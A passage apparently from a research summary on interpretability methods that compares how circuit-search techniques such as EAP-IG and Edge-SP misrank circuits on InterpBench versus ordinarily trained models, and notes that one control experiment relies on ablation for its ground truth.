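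The search methods also rank differently on built and ordinary models. Under resampling, EAP-IG's circuits had the lowest misranking rate on InterpBench and the highest on the ordinary models, while Edge-SP's showed the reverse. This is partly because EAP-IG's InterpBench circuits often agreed with the model perfectly, and the score cannot misrank two circuits with the same Q. Geng and colleagues caution that the two groups of models also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits, so the higher overall rates in ordinary models do not prove that natural training causes more misranking.

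In their control experiment with two rules, Bayat Makou and colleagues let training form the mechanisms and used ablation to confirm that the rules relied on different components. Their ground truth therefore depends on ablation.
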